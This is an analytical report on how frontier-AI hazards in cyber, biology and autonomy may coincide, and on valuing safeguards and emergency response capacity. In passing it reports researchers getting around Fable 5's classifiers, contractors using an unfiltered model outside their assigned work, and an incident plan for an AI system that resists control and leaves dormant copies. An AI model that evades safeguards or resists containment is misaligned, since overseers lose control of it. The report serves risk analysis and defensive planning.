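Most decisions so far have been precautionary. Anthropic introduced its biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same for biology with ChatGPT agent that July and for cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, saying both times that it lacked definitive evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 on the same basis.

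Anthropic expected models after Opus 4.5 to come close to its AI research threshold and promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) covers the February report. In an amended securities filing in November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

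Google DeepMind sets early warnings below its danger thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered one for cyber in spring 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered one for CBRN that August.

In the table, a dash means that none of these decisions concerned that domain.

| Date | Model | Cyber | Biological | Autonomy, including AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early warning | – | – |
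| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | – | Precautionary | – |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | – | Precautionary | – |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | – | Early warning (CBRN) | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | Precautionary report, near the threshold |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Precautionary | – | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Measured jump, no formal threshold | – | – |
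| By July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | – | Stricter filters as a precaution | Misalignment rating raised to "low" |
| August 2026 | Astra | Precautionary, at the "critical" level | – | – |
| November 2026 | No single Claude model | – | – | Precautionary |

No release in the table has a measured threshold crossing in two domains. Mythos 5 comes closest, but neither entry in its row is a declared crossing. At OpenAI, the first precautionary decisions on biology and cyber came seven months apart. At Anthropic, the first biological safeguards and the Mythos cyber results came eleven months apart, while releases around that time were only two to two and a half months apart. Given those dates, the formula puts the chance of a shared release at zero, and assuming that thresholds are half a doubling apart seems pessimistic.

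The dates of these decisions are weak evidence of when the abilities arrived. A cautious company acts early in the domain that worries it most, which can spread the decisions out even if the abilities arrive together. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August report updated its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has technically crossed. Each revision changes *d* without any change in the models.

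Tests may also show models crossing danger thresholds less often. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about Model 2 because the company's most concrete tests no longer show improvements. If tests in several domains become too easy at about the same time, a company may have to take precautions in all those domains for one release, whether or not the dangerous abilities have arrived together.

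Faster progress would shrink the gaps too. If OpenAI's seven-month gap halved to three and a half months, two such thresholds would have a 42% chance of being crossed in the same release, assuming a release every six months. For autonomy, the relevant date is often when a company starts using the model internally. Model 2 could already act on Anthropic's own systems, even though the company had no plans to release it.

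When separate releases cross two danger thresholds, the later model will usually be above both. If one model crosses the biological threshold and another crosses the cyber threshold seven months later, people have those seven months to prepare for the cyber hazard, but after that they will usually face both hazards from the same model.

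## Valuing safeguards for one domain against safeguards for all

If one model poses several hazards, its developer can spend money on safeguards for a single domain, such as a biology filter, or on upstream safeguards that cover every domain, such as better protection against theft. The better choice depends on how closely the domains are linked and on which measure of risk the developer wants to reduce, because a safeguard may reduce one measure of risk much more than another.

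### Removing one risk from the example

Suppose a perfect safeguard removes the biological risk from the main example and leaves cyber and autonomy at 10% each. If the domains are independent, the total risk falls from 27.1% to 19%, a cut of 8.1 percentage points. With the shared driver, it falls from 21.5% to 16.75%, a cut of 4.8 points.

The safeguard prevents 100 biological catastrophes per 1,000 periods in both cases. The difference lies in what else happens in those 100 periods.

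| Other catastrophes in the same period | If independent | With the shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 47.8 |
| One | 18 | 39.4 |
| Two | 1 | 12.8 |

Preventing the biological catastrophe lowers the total risk only in the first row, where no other catastrophe occurs. In the second row, it reduces two catastrophes to one, which lowers the joint risk by 1.8 points if the domains are independent and by 3.9 points with the driver. In the third row, it reduces three catastrophes to two, which may save a great many lives but changes neither the total risk nor the joint risk. The expected number of catastrophes includes all three rows, so it falls by 0.1 with or without the driver.

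An upstream safeguard works differently. Suppose better security halves the driver's probability, from 20% to 10%, and changes nothing else.

| Safeguard | Cut in total risk | Cut in expected number | Cut in joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biological risk, independent domains | 8.1 points | 0.10 | 1.8 points |
| Remove biological risk, shared driver | 4.8 points | 0.10 | 3.9 points |
| Halve the driver's probability | 7.1 points | 0.11 | 3.5 points |

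Halving the shared driver's probability reduces the total risk more than removing the biological risk does. On the other two measures, the two safeguards are nearly equal. The comparison favors the biological safeguard because it assumes a perfect one, which is much harder to build than one that works half the time. A safeguard that halved the biological risk would cut the total by only 2.4 points.

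### Why a low figure is no reason to drop a safeguard

Total risk counts a blackout and a pandemic as one catastrophe each, so a committee that looked only at total risk might spend everything on the driver even when removing the biological risk would save more lives. Suppose a biological catastrophe kills 1 million people and a cyber or autonomy catastrophe kills 100,000. Expected deaths are then 120,000 per period, however the domains are linked. Removing the biological risk prevents 100,000 of those deaths, while halving the driver's probability prevents 45,000.

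The value of a domain safeguard also depends on which others are already in place. With the shared driver, removing the first domain's risk cuts the total by 4.8 points, removing the second cuts it by another 6.75, and removing the third by another 10. The third cut is the largest because no other catastrophe can then happen in the same period. Valuing each safeguard as if it were the first gives a sum of 14.3 points, but the three together remove the full 21.5.

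Upstream safeguards also leave some risk untouched. If the driver never arrived, the total risk would still be 7.3%. People don't need a leaked model to attempt something dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to misuse Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations and biological misuse. David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at a non-profit that works on weapons risks, discusses the biological cases in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He thinks the risks remain manageable because companies and governments are investing in safeguards and detection. The cases show that some people try, but not how many attempts went unnoticed, so they are better evidence for having domain safeguards than for how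 well the safeguards work.

### When safeguards fail together

Developers usually use several safeguards against one hazard. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes training its model to decline dangerous requests, adding automatic filters that block them, and searching past conversations for patterns of misuse. None of these is reliable alone, so the company depends on the combination, which is called defence in depth.

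How much the combination adds depends on why the safeguards fail. Suppose there are three and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If half of each one's failures come from a single cause that disables all three (the beta-factor model with a β of 0.5), the figure is:

0.05 + 0.05³ ≈ 5%

That is 50 times higher. Adding the second and third safeguards only halves the failure rate of the first alone, and a fourth or fifth would make almost no difference. Perfecting each safeguard in every respect except the shared cause would not help much either, but halving the probability of the shared cause would halve the combined failure rate.

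During Anthropic's eleven-month lapse with contractors, for example, The Next Web reports that the internal setting that switched off the biological filters also switched off logging, so flagged conversations never reached anyone who could review them. About 50,000 people had this kind of access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks would not have stopped even an attacker with basic skills.

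After discovering the gap, Anthropic had an AI model search the old transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The episode probably did little harm, but Anthropic now thinks other gaps like this are more likely to exist. An analyst should raise the estimate for shared failures rather than the failure rate for the filter alone, because logging was lost too.

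The same arithmetic applies to safeguards against different hazards. If one wrong setting can switch off both the cyber and biological filters, the setting belongs on the map as a shared driver. Safeguards run by different organisations are less likely to share a fault. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can still screen its customers when an AI developer's filters are off.

### Fable 5's filters and their cost

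Claude Fable 5 is probably the best-documented case of domain safeguards on a very capable model. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When they detect one, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user is told.

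A third classifier screens for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. This is an upstream safeguard, because a model trained that way could have many of Fable 5's skills and none of its filters. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also gives weaker answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. That restriction acts on a shared driver too, since AI research can raise the risk in every domain.

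The filters seem strong. In Anthropic's tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to get past them. Outsiders in a programme that paid for successes did try, for more than 1,000 hours, and found no method that worked across a wide range of requests. The UK's AISI made some progress towards such a method in a short testing period. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make such filters perfect.

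On average, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected some users much more than others. Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology at launch, so a biologist lost most of the model's benefit, while a novelist might never have noticed the classifiers. The company narrowed the filter in August, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. So roughly 85 of every 100 such switches at launch were for requests that Anthropic let Fable 5 answer two months later. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which still ruled out professional drug development.

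Cyber filters can also weaken defence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) notes that businesses may struggle to use Fable 5 to protect their networks for the same reason that hackers may struggle to use it to attack them. If so, the weaker defence offsets some of the filter's benefit within the cyber domain.

Anthropic considered holding the model back until the biology filter was more precise, which it estimates would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A delay would have protected against all three hazards while it lasted but made every user wait, whereas the filter protected against one hazard and burdened people who ask about biology. Anthropic was right to compare these two options, although it earns money from releases and so had a reason to prefer the filter.

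Developers can also lift the filters in one domain for selected users. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the biological filters off and the cyber filters on. By November, organisations could apply through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Biologists who pass the check can get help with biology without also getting help with hacking, which delaying the whole model would not allow.

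### What still works after a leak

The classifiers run alongside the model on computers that the developer controls. They are not part of the weights, so they don't protect against a stolen copy. This matters a great deal if the hazards' shared cause is a leak of the weights.

In the main example, a perfect biological filter of this kind would remove the 2.5% risk in periods without a leak and leave the 40% risk in periods with one. Removing dangerous material from the training data is less thorough but still works after a leak. Suppose it halves the biological risk in both kinds of period.

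| Safeguard, with a leak as the driver | Cut in total risk | Cut in expected number | Cut in joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect biological filter that protects only the developer's service | 1.9 points | 0.02 | 0.1 points |
| Data removal that halves the biological risk everywhere | 2.4 points | 0.05 | 2.0 points |
| Weight security that halves the chance of a leak | 7.1 points | 0.11 | 3.5 points |

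The filter does almost nothing to reduce the joint risk, because nearly all coinciding catastrophes happen after a leak, when the filter no longer works. If the driver were something that left the filter working, such as a general jump in skills, the filter would be worth the full 4.8 points. An analyst therefore needs to check whether each safeguard works in the situation where it is most needed.

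Data removal may cut the risk by less than half. It looks more promising in biology than in cyber, where Moonshot's data filtering left most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking skill in place. Data removal also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vetted researchers, whereas a developer could switch off a filter on the deployed model for them.

Securing the weights has very little effect on ordinary users, since they never handle them. Anthropic's August risk report lists weight security among the safeguards against misaligned AI. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of how the company assessed Mythos Preview, lists the same kind of measure, controls against weight theft, among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. In the example, halving the chance of a leak lowers each domain estimate from 10% to 6.25%. A biology team that had to pay for this alone would see a benefit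 of 3.75 percentage points, while the benefit across all three domains is 11.25 points. A company that gives each team its own budget could therefore easily spend too little on weight security, even if every team calculated its own benefit correctly.

### Staged access and the June 2026 withdrawal

A developer can also limit who gets the model. Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with about 40 organisations that maintain critical computer systems, and in June 2026 it said it would add 150 more. OpenAI gave its cyber model to hundreds of partners and planned to add thousands. Staged access reduces the number of people who could misuse any of a model's skills, so it works in several domains at once, but it also excludes people with legitimate uses for the model. Some security experts praised Anthropic's caution, while others complained that too few researchers could study the model or use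 it for defence.

Staged access also works only as well as the developer controls who has it. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They had had access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks. The company cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. A gap like this exposes all of the model's capabilities, regardless of which hazard prompted the restriction.

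The broadest measure so far came from the US government. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

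The concern behind the order seems to have been narrow. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model identified some software flaws and showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in getting the order lifted. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't easily weigh the government's side.

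The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often than before, so the episode continued to inconvenience users after the model came back.

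In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all releases of new frontier models. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a clear legal process. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

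As a safeguard, the withdrawal was extremely broad and fairly weak. The filters had affected fewer than one session in 20, while the order affected all of them. Users could still use Opus 4.8, which reduced the loss. The testing firm Vals AI rated Fable 5's overall performance only 5% higher than Opus 4.8's, although the gap was larger on long and complex tasks. Attackers could also use Opus 4.8, which could already find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Meanwhile, network defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

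The order may have done more good in biology, though nobody gave that as its purpose. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and for 19 days nobody outside the company could use it. But if the period in the main example were a year and the driver were equally likely to arrive on any day, blocking it for 19 days would lower its probability only from 20% to about 19%, and the total risk by 0.7 percentage points. To matter, a pause needs either to last much longer than that or to give people time to fix something.

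### How people divide money among risks

All these comparisons assume that decision-makers can see how a safeguard changes the overall risk. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested whether people can do this. The study gave 2,072 Americans a series of imaginary problems, each with three independent risks to humanity's survival and $100 million to spend. For each risk, participants saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that chance. They had to minimize the chance that any disaster happened.

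Humanity has to survive all three hazards, so the survival probabilities multiply. A safeguard that adds fewer percentage points to one probability can therefore raise overall survival more than a safeguard that adds more to another. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%.

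Elga and colleagues show that the right choice depends on a ratio for each risk:

chance of surviving the risk / improvement if it received the whole budget

Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to points gained per dollar. Spending raises that ratio, and once it reaches the next lowest, the two risks should share the money so that their ratios rise together. Suppose two risks have survival chances of 30% and 50%, and spending the whole $100 million budget on either would add 40 points. The best plan is to spend $75 million on the first and $25 million on the second, which raises both to 60% and the overall survival chance to 36%. Splitting the money evenly or spending it all on the first gives 35%.

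Participants divided the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but took far too little account of how low each survival chance was. In a simple model of their choices, they put only about a quarter as much weight on survival chances as the best allocations required. It didn't help to describe the problem in terms of survival, or to show participants how many times the full budget would multiply each survival chance, even though those multipliers are very nearly the answer. More than half of the people who saw the multipliers failed a check of whether they were following the task.

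The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to see the study repeated with policymakers. In the experiment, spending reduced each risk at a constant rate, whereas real safeguards usually get more expensive as the easy improvements run out. The experiment is also an incomplete guide to AI hazards because none of its options acted on all three risks at once.

After Elga posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers raised a different problem. One pointed out that in the study's opening example, humanity has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three risks. If every risk is 10% or lower, the reader argued, funders can simply add up the reductions and fund whatever reduces risk most per dollar. Elga largely agreed. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to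 the second. If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more.

The reply is right for risks as small as those in the main example, where dependence matters much more. If three 10% risks are independent, cutting one of them by a tenth, to 9%, lowers the total by 0.81 points, close to the full point that simple addition would give. With the shared driver, the same cut lowers the total by only 0.48 points.

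Elga and colleagues' practical advice holds up better than the ratio. They recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of a list of separate projects. In the shared-driver case, a safeguard that halves one domain's risk cuts the total by 2.4 points. Someone choosing from a list of separate safeguards would therefore value three of them at 7.2 points, almost exactly the same as halving the driver's probability. Adopted together, the three cut the total by 8.8 points.

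### Ord on combined risks

The philosopher Toby Ord had discussed much of this in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, and Elga credits an appendix to it with the point that the effect fades when risks are small. The effect can be surprisingly strong when risks are large. If one independent risk is 90% and another is 10%, the total is 91%. Removing the larger risk cuts the total by 81 percentage points, while removing the smaller cuts it by 1, although the larger is only nine times as likely.

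Ord also considers risks that are not independent. When two risks overlap, so that either would cause disaster in the same future, the total risk is lower than if they were independent, but removing only one of them achieves less. This is why the biological safeguard loses almost half its effect on total risk when the domains share a driver. Ord distinguishes direct threats from *risk factors*, which make other threats more likely without being catastrophes themselves. A leaked model fits that description well.

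Ord suggests that if all risks are equally easy to reduce, or nobody knows which is easiest, each should get resources in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. He credits this rule to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and doesn't derive it. Its assumption seems doubtful here, since specialists understand how to engineer pandemic defences much better than how to keep an AI system's goals in line with its developer's.

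Shared drivers cause a second difficulty. In the main example, removing any one domain would lower the total risk by 4.8 points, and removing the driver would lower it by 14.2. These four contributions add up to 28.6 points, more than the total risk of 21.5%, because the catastrophes counted in the driver's contribution are also counted in the domains'. If the developer divides the money among the domains alone, each gets a third and the driver gets nothing, but if the driver is included, it gets about half. The rule doesn't determine which list to use, so the developer has to compare the plans directly.

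## Sizing response capacity for crises that coincide

Safeguards leave some risk, so a government also has to decide how many crises its responders should be able to handle at once. When responders are limited, a second crisis usually gets fewer experienced people and slower decisions than the first. Dependence between the hazards then raises expected harm, even though the expected number of catastrophes in the main example stays at 0.3.

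### When the second crisis costs more than the first

Suppose one crisis costs 1 unit of harm, two in the same period cost 3, and three cost 6. The expected loss is then:

- Independent domains: 0.243 × 1 + 0.027 × 3 + 0.001 × 6 = 0.33
- Shared driver: 0.1434 × 1 + 0.0591 × 3 + 0.0128 × 6 = 0.40

The shared driver raises the expected loss by a fifth without adding a single crisis.

With these costs, each crisis costs 1 unit and each pair of crises costs 1 more. Two crises make one pair and three crises make three pairs, so:

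expected loss = sum of domain estimates + sum of pair risks

The expected total is 0.3 + 0.03 = 0.33 units if the domains are independent and 0.3 + 0.0975, or about 0.40, with the shared driver. A planner who knows how likely each pair of catastrophes is to coincide doesn't have to choose between a copula and a shared-driver model, because every model with the same pair probabilities gives the same 0.40. This no longer holds if a third crisis overwhelms the response completely. If three crises together count as 10 units, the shared-driver model gives 0.45, while a model in which catastrophes come only alone or all together gives 0.53.

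The same arithmetic gives the value of extra response teams. Suppose each team can fully handle one crisis, the first crisis beyond the number of teams causes 2 units of harm, and the second causes 3.

| Teams | Cost of one, two and three crises | Expected loss if independent | Expected loss with the shared driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1, 3, 6 | 0.330 | 0.398 |
| Two | 1, 2, 4 | 0.301 | 0.313 |
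| Three | 1, 2, 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

A second team saves 0.085 units if the domains share the driver, almost three times as much as if they are independent. A third team adds little in either case. Prevention can still be the better choice, since halving the driver's probability would save 0.16 units with only one team in place.

The second team provides 98% of its value in the fifth of periods when the driver arrives. If the government could find out about a leak quickly, it could keep the second team in reserve and call it up only after a leak. It would lose hardly any of the benefit, provided the reserve was already trained and the warning came before the crises.

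### Hurricanes and full hospitals

Nobody has measured how costs rise when AI catastrophes coincide. The best available evidence comes from natural disasters and the COVID-19 pandemic.

Hurricane Helene reached Florida on 26 September 2024, and Hurricane Milton followed 13 days later. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how this depleted the staff available at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the national response to disasters. The share of FEMA's incident management staff who were free to deploy fell from 17% in September to 4% by 1 November. Some groups had almost nobody left, including those who help survivors apply for aid (9 of 2,585 available) and those who move supplies (13 of 1,637).

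FEMA filled the gaps with people who weren't fully trained for the work, such as staff who normally manage grants. They often had to pass applications on to experienced colleagues, and in December the agency had a backlog of about 500,000 such applications. Losses could plausibly rise faster than the number of crises in this way, because each responder who isn't fully trained takes up some of a trained one's time.

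The two hurricanes were only part of the cause. About a third of the staff had been free in January 2024, and that share had already halved by June because people were working on more than 80 earlier disasters and emergencies. A planner who counted everyone on the payroll as available when Helene arrived would have overestimated the available staff sixfold. These figures measure how stretched the staff were, not whether the shortage led to extra deaths or damage.

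Hospital data come closer to measuring harm. In *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), French, Hulse and colleagues (2021) compared intensive care occupancy with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level. They estimated that about 12,000 additional excess deaths would follow two weeks after units across the country were 75% full. Above 100%, the estimate was 80,000, almost seven times as many deaths for a load one-third higher.

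That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of running out of capacity. The deaths include those from COVID-19 itself, and a worse outbreak both fills hospitals and kills more people. The type of regression French and colleagues used also normally assumes an exponential curve, so the steepening partly reflects that assumption. They describe full units as a marker of wider problems, such as cancelled services, not as a direct cause of the deaths.

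A later study looked at how the death rate among COVID-19 patients changed as their hospitals filled up. According to ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave* (2024), it attributed about 7,375 deaths between July and November 2021, or one in five, to hospital strain. That means strain raised deaths by a quarter above what they would have been without it.

In the main example, two crises together cause 50% more loss than they would separately. If the hospital figure is a better guide and the increase is only 25%, each pair adds an extra half unit of loss. The expected loss is then 0.315 for independent domains and 0.349 with the shared driver, so the driver raises it by about a tenth instead of a fifth. An analyst should probably report both versions, since the effect of a pandemic on one country's hospitals is a loose guide to the effect of a blackout and a pandemic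 together.

### Listing needs and testing the plan

A planner first lists what each crisis would need, then marks every resource that more than one crisis uses. Here is an invented example for a small country.

| Resource | Available | Cyber | Biological | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Emergency leadership teams | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratories | 20 | 0, but 10 lose power | 15 | 0 |
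| Public communications teams | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The country can handle any one of these crises. It can also just manage a biological and an autonomy crisis together, with no AI specialists, leadership teams or communications teams to spare. A cyber and an autonomy crisis together need 80 AI specialists, 20 more than it has. It also can't handle a cyber and a biological crisis together, because the blackout leaves only 10 laboratories working and the pandemic needs 15. The blackout response itself uses no laboratories, so a planner who looked only for resources that both crises use would miss this shortage. The list should therefore also record what each crisis disables. All three crises together need more of every resource in the table than the country has.

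The test shows where money would help most. Backup power for five laboratories would fix one of the failing pairs, and 20 more AI specialists would fix the other. The specialists may be more urgent because cyber and autonomy are probably the most closely linked domains. FEMA's experience shows that the "available" column should count only people who are free on an ordinary day.

The plan also needs an estimate of how long crises overlap, since two catastrophes in the same year may be ten months apart, by which time the first may be over. The overlap is the time the first crisis keeps a resource busy minus the gap before the second one arrives. If two crises strike at random times in a period of length *T*, and each keeps responders busy for a time *R*:

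chance that they overlap = 1 − (1 − *R*/*T*)²

When *T* is a year, the chance is 16% if responders are busy for one month, 44% for three months and 75% for six.

A shared driver also tends to shorten the gap between crises. If a leaked model leads to both crises within six months of the leak, responders who are busy for three months face an overlap 75% of the time instead of 44%. If we count the extra loss only when crises overlap, the expected loss is about 0.37 with the shared driver and 0.31 for independent domains. Gaps could also be short if a single model release crosses several danger thresholds.

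Resources recover at different speeds, so a single recovery time for the whole response is misleading. A leadership team might be free again within weeks, while engineers could be busy for years. GAO reports that the US Army Corps of Engineers still had staff working on the 2023 Maui wildfire in August 2025.

### The specialists are already busy

Any extra work for cybersecurity specialists would add to a large backlog. AI models can now find software flaws much faster than people can fix them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview with organisations that maintain critical software turned up more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

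By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The share actually patched is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but a patch protects only those who install it. Anthropic was holding back other confirmed flaws because neither it nor its partners had the capacity to report them. Its models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376.

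Commercial software has the same problem. *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and another 1,093 in November. It also cites Google's count of newly disclosed flaws, which rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Attackers were exploiting only about 18 a month, but defenders can't know in advance which ones attackers will exploit.

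McMillan (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that firms that respond to cyberattacks were turning away business. If this is widespread, a government whose national emergency plan relies on hiring such firms may find that they have nobody to send.

### The outages of November 2026

A week of outages in November showed how hard it can be to tell whether several crises are under way or only one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the US for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase's banking services were delayed on 16 November, and the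 next day there were failures at Apple and on a classified network at the National Security Agency.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. Hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment in old technology. The headline suggests another explanation, that people may pay more attention to outages after the first big one.

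The evidence of an indirect link to AI is better at the NSA. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did not come back up after this patching. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Former security officials said that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

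The outages are poor evidence for a shared driver, so an analyst shouldn't raise the estimated correlation between catastrophes because of them. They matter more for response capacity, because unrelated failures still need engineers in the same week. Hurried patches, though meant as a defence, can also cause new failures that the same engineers then have to repair. Somebody also has to rule out an attack after each failure, which takes more decision time when real attacks and faulty updates arrive together.

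### Plans for AI emergencies

Most plans for AI emergencies deal with one domain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan for autonomy, and it builds on earlier frameworks from organisations such as RAND and Apollo Research. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which are automatic stops like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. If a system is hostile, he recommends that officials escalate step by step, from isolating it to shutting down networks, data centres and, in the worst case, power.

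Some of those measures would make another crisis worse. Shutting down networks could cut off the laboratories and hospitals dealing with a pandemic, and cutting the power would isolate them even more. Gruetzemacher also argues that responders must remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, since a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices. Waiting is sensible in a single crisis, but it lengthens recovery and makes an overlap with another crisis more likely. If a pandemic has already begun, leaders might have to choose between restoring hospital networks early and keeping an AI system contained.

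The plan leaves detection and verification to others, yet coinciding crises could cause the most trouble at those stages. Officials who mistake a faulty patch for a hostile AI system might shut down networks unnecessarily. If they make the opposite mistake, the AI system has more time to spread.

Gruetzemacher's proposals for resilience are better suited to coinciding crises. He prioritizes food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power, which would also help in a blackout or a pandemic. He also thinks leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends coordination across domains, public health plans and agreed ways of communicating in a crisis. These measures are good candidates for early spending because their value doesn't depend on guessing which crises will coincide.

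General disaster staff are another shared resource, and the US has been cutting them. FEMA deployed 13,500 employees in response to the 2024 hurricanes, the largest deployment in its history. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that more than 4,300 people left the agency in the 2025 fiscal year. FEMA made its cuts without analysing how many staff it needed, and it withdrew its strategic plan. It can't run the test in the table above because it has no agreed figures for what it needs.

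AI specialists are even scarcer. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the government struggles to compete for these specialists because of pay caps and slow hiring, and proposes a part-time reserve of technologists.

A reserve would help, but planners could easily count its members twice. If a leaked model causes a crisis, the company that built it will need its own experts just when the government calls them up. The US Environmental Protection Agency already has this problem. GAO found that the agency has no staff who work only on natural disasters and instead sends its 210 to 260 oil and chemical spill coordinators, which creates backlogs in their usual work.

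### An AI threat fusion center

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a permanent centre where the US government and AI companies would share classified information about threats. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. She describes the government's handling of the June 2026 model withdrawal as a "pickup game" in which both sides improvised the rules.

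Companies would report suspicious behaviour by users and dangerous abilities in their models. Intelligence agencies would tell companies what real attackers are trying to do, so companies could design better safeguards. The centre would also test models using classified information and pass on warnings in a crisis. Its core staff would have security clearances, and some would be on loan from industry.

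Companies face serious legal obstacles to sharing information. Export controls can make it a crime for a company to share findings that might help someone build a weapon, so saying nothing is often safer. Competing companies that pool information may also break antitrust law. Hersman recommends legal protection for companies that share information in good faith, and firewalls to stop regulators and police from using that information to punish them.

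The centre would help with coinciding crises mainly by giving the government more time to prepare. In the main example, news of a leak raises the joint risk from 7.2% to 35%. If the centre confirmed a leak early, the government would know when to call up its second response team. After a first catastrophe, the centre could help investigators work out whether the other domains are in danger.

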